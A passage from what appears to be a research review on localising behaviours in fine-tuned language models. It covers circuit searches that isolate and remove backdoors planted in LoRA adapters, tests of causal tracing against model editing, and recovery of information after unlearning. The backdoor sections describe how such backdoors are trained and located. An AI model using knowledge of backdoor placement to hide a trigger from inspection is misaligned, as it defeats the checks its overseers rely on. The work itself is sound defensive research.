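| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
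| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% | 104% | 102% |

In all 75 models, removing the circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9 per cent of the 4,000 extra prompts, leaving at most three backdoor answers per model. Some of these may be false alarms, because the test counted any answer containing the backdoor phrase, and one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to a statement about hating chores.

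In the best cases, TopKLoRA's circuits were about ten times smaller than those of dense LoRAs. The median circuit for all layers of Gemma-2-2B has about 400 coordinates in 182 matrices, roughly two per matrix. This fits the idea that a learned behaviour can occupy very few directions in each matrix but spread through the whole network. Stopping the backdoor takes even fewer coordinates than reproducing it. Removing the top 1.2 to 6.8 per cent was enough with TopKLoRA, compared with 20.6 to 38.9 per cent with dense LoRA.

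The dense LoRA for all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B shows why the chosen coordinates should be compared with random ones. Its circuits passed the necessity and sufficiency tests, and removing them usually left instruction-following intact. But removing a random set of the same size usually stopped the backdoor too, so the backdoor did not depend specifically on the chosen coordinates.

The contrast between the two kinds of adapter is somewhat unfair to dense LoRA. Dense LoRA circuits usually contain more than half the adapter, so the random sets do too, and removing that much would probably break most behaviours. A better comparison would use random sets the same size as the smaller group whose removal is enough to stop the backdoor. The raw coordinates of a dense LoRA are also arbitrary, and a search over its singular components might find smaller circuits. The results show that TopKLoRA makes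 a backdoor easier to isolate, but they don't establish how widely a dense LoRA spreads it.

### Weaker results with one layer

Adapters on a single layer often failed the specificity test. Removing the circuit from the single-layer Gemma models lowered their average instruction-following score, as rated by a language model on a scale from 1 to 5, from 2.78 to 1.66. Models trained without the backdoor scored 2.76, and the original model scored 1.02. With adapters on nine layers, removing the circuit lowered the average only from 3.15 to 3.06. The larger Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its improvement in every run, even with an adapter on only one layer.

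A higher rank didn't solve the problem. In an earlier version of the experiment, single-layer Gemma adapters of rank 256 kept a median of only 45 per cent of their improvement. At ranks 8 and 16, none of the six single-layer adapters had a circuit that passed the tests. A small adapter may not have enough coordinates to keep the backdoor separate from instruction-following, which is a reason to be cautious about rank-one adapters that have to learn several things at once.

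Poor specificity can also come from the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, removing the chosen material did less damage to other knowledge in models that kept different knowledge more separate.

### Circuits planted in a known place

The search could pass these tests and still fail to find a circuit whose location is known. To check this, Masiak and colleagues trained nine-layer Gemma adapters in which examples with the trigger could update only the first few of each matrix's 64 coordinates, while ordinary examples could update all of them. The table gives medians over two or three runs.

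| Coordinates per matrix open to the backdoor | Total planted | Size of circuit found | Share of circuit inside planted set | Share expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |

Removing all the planted coordinates stopped the backdoor on every one of the 4,000 prompts, so the planting worked. The search found the planted coordinates far more often than expected by chance, and in models trained without restricting the backdoor to those coordinates, the overlap with them was only 11 per cent. But when the planted set was small, more than half of the circuit the search found lay outside it. The extra coordinates aren't necessarily mistakes, since coordinates trained on ordinary text may help the planted ones work.

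When the researchers kept all the planted coordinates and removed the rest of the adapter, the backdoor worked well enough to pass the sufficiency test in only 2 of 11 models, although a smaller selection of those coordinates passed in all 11. The success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent with the first 10 to 30 coordinates, then fell as the researchers added more. Some planted coordinates evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing, so a set can fail the test even though part of it would pass.

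Circuits also aren't unique. When the researchers went through the coordinates of single-layer Gemma adapters in random order, they still found circuits that passed, but the median size rose from 22 to 61 per cent of the adapter. The sets that survived elimination in different orders overlapped by only 7 to 23 per cent, around a shared core of three to nine coordinates. Some overlap is expected, because if two circuits shared no coordinates, removing one would leave the other in place and the backdoor would keep working unless other coordinates suppressed it.

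The procedure requires prompts that contain the trigger, so it can't find an unknown backdoor. It is most useful after a method such as WeightWatch has flagged a suspicious prompt.

### Strength is not importance

Many methods for finding a concept start with the strongest directions. In *FRAMES2LORA*, Suri, Baskar and Manocha (2026) tested how well strength predicts usefulness. Their system turns a video into a rank-16 LoRA, which lets a model answer questions about the video without having it in the input. They split each adapter into its 16 rank-one pieces and measured each piece's strength as the product of the lengths of its read and write vectors. They kept or removed pieces and scored the model's captions for 500 videos by word overlap with reference captions. The captions scored 0.1262 with the full adapter and 0.0561 without an adapter.

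| Number of pieces (k) | Keep the k strongest | Keep k random pieces | Keep the k weakest | Remove the k strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0894 | 0.0709 | 0.0556 | 0.1317 |
| 2 | 0.1097 | 0.0712 | 0.0662 | 0.1277 |
| 4 | 0.1196 | 0.0991 | 0.0803 | 0.1275 |
| 8 | 0.1264 | 0.1215 | 0.1128 | 0.1128 |

As in the truncation experiments on shortcuts, strong pieces were more useful than random ones, and random ones more useful than weak ones. The strongest piece alone gave 48 per cent of the full adapter's improvement, but removing it raised the score from 0.1262 to 0.1317, so it wasn't necessary. The confidence intervals overlap, and Suri and colleagues call the increase suggestive. A video-by-video comparison would be more sensitive, since both scores come from the same videos. Even if the increase is due to chance, there is no sign that removing the strongest piece did harm.

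The strongest piece had the same position in the adapter for all 500 videos. Suri and colleagues suggest that it may carry a general captioning style, and that removing it leaves more room for each video's content. If so, someone looking for a video's content in the strongest direction would instead find the style that all the adapters share.

Strength was also a misleading way to compare layers. Some early layers received large updates, but removing those updates hardly changed the probability of the reference answers. Removing the updates to several later layers lowered that probability much more.

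### Does knowing the location help with editing?

Localisation would be especially useful if it showed where to edit, but in experiments by Hase and colleagues, causal tracing hardly predicted where ROME edits would work. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9, and edits there worked even for many facts that tracing placed in other layers.

One weakness of the main comparison is that ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, where it was lower. The choice of layer therefore explained nearly all the variation in success, which left very little for tracing to explain.

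Further experiments make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and added four new goals:

- make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject;
- erase the correct answer;
- make the correct answer more likely;
- force the correct answer even when noise hides the subject.

Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation in success. Although this left much more to explain, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with the last goal, which uses the same noisy input as tracing.

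Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact while recalling it, whereas editing shows where a change can override that fact. Many layers could store a given fact, even if only some do. They tested short factual statements in English on models of up to six billion parameters, so the result might not apply to other kinds of knowledge.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that tracing results can depend on wording. For three prompts about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, tracing pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. This is only one fact, but it suggests that tracing can't reliably identify a single layer. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, two other localisation methods closely agreed with tracing, so the weak match between tracing and editing in Dream was not specific to tracing. Edits to Dream worked across a wide range of layers.

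*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small benefit from tracing. Editing the layers chosen by tracing, instead of always editing the last three, raised the success rate on Gemma 3 from 94.8 to 95.2 per cent. One of the two stricter measures improved by four points, but the other fell by more than two. The last layers are also a weak baseline, since Hase and colleagues had already found that ROME does worst in the last layer.

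### Which kind of localisation

The strongest counterargument is that causal tracing targets the wrong stage of factual recall. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. First, certain MLP layers look up information about the subject and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the answer and put it into the required form. Tracing measures effects on the final output, so it tends to favour the extraction stage.

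Researchers looked for the layers where a model looks up an athlete's sport by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from the model's internal state and noting where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give some athletes a different sport. The edits carried over to multiple-choice questions, where the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits at other locations. After edits guided by tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers with nearly 100 per cent accuracy.

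These results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. To make the model give a new answer, an edit only has to override the old one, and edits at many locations can do this. It is harder to remove the old information so that other questions can't bring it out, and the choice of location seems to matter more for this. The advantage of choosing the location was much smaller when Guo and colleagues edited the model to name a different sport for every player of one sport.

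Comparing a chosen location with random ones can also mislead if the edits are poor. Wang and Veitch first tried to increase truthfulness with a simple steering method, which worked far better at the chosen attention heads than at random ones. This advantage largely disappeared when they optimised the edits. A fair comparison therefore needs the best possible edit at each location. Removal tests mostly avoid this problem because setting a direction to zero leaves nothing to optimise.

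### Does the concept come back?

A behaviour can disappear from a model's answers while the information behind it remains. Recovery tests check for this in two ways. The first asks for the information in another form, such as a multiple-choice question. In a stronger version of this test, MEMENTO's trained vectors recovered most of the original answers after factual edits. The second trains the model briefly on related material to see whether the removed information returns.

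The retraining data must not teach the answers being tested. Guo and colleagues retrained their edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the removed information after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. The test isn't always informative. Retraining recovered nothing after edits to CounterFact facts, whichever location the researchers had edited. When they had changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half of those players taught the model that the others played basketball too.

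Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested whether unlearning methods could find the weights that held a piece of information, using models where those weights were known. They taught the models personal details of invented people, and let training on each group of people change only a random 5 per cent sample drawn from most of the model's weights. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a weight holding the information to be removed above one that did not. The best existing method scored 0.515, where guessing would give 0.5. A method given the correct weights scored 0.915.

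AlphaEdit's poor score doesn't show that it chose the wrong directions, because the test was unfair to low-rank edits. The information was in individual weights scattered at random. A low-rank update changes whole patterns across a matrix, so it can't single out those weights.

The recovery results are more informative. After brief training on other people's details, models treated with two of the existing methods, including AlphaEdit, output many of the removed email addresses. Models treated with the method that was given the correct weights output the fewest. However, that method did no better than the best existing method on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and with another existing method the larger model output no phone numbers. Accurate localisation seems to make removal more durable, but Boglioni and colleagues also show that some information stays hidden without it.

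| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | The behaviour depends on these directions | They may only support it, and other abilities may depend on them too |
| Sufficiency | These directions can produce the behaviour without the rest of the update | Other sets may also be able to, and the original weights may do much of the work |
| Specificity | Removing them spares the abilities tested | Untested abilities may suffer |
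| Random sets of equal size | The choice of directions matters, not just their number | A different set may work equally well |
| Planted circuit | The search can find a circuit in a known place | Naturally learned concepts may be harder to find |
| Recovery | The concept doesn't return under the prompts and retraining tried | A stronger attempt may still bring it back |
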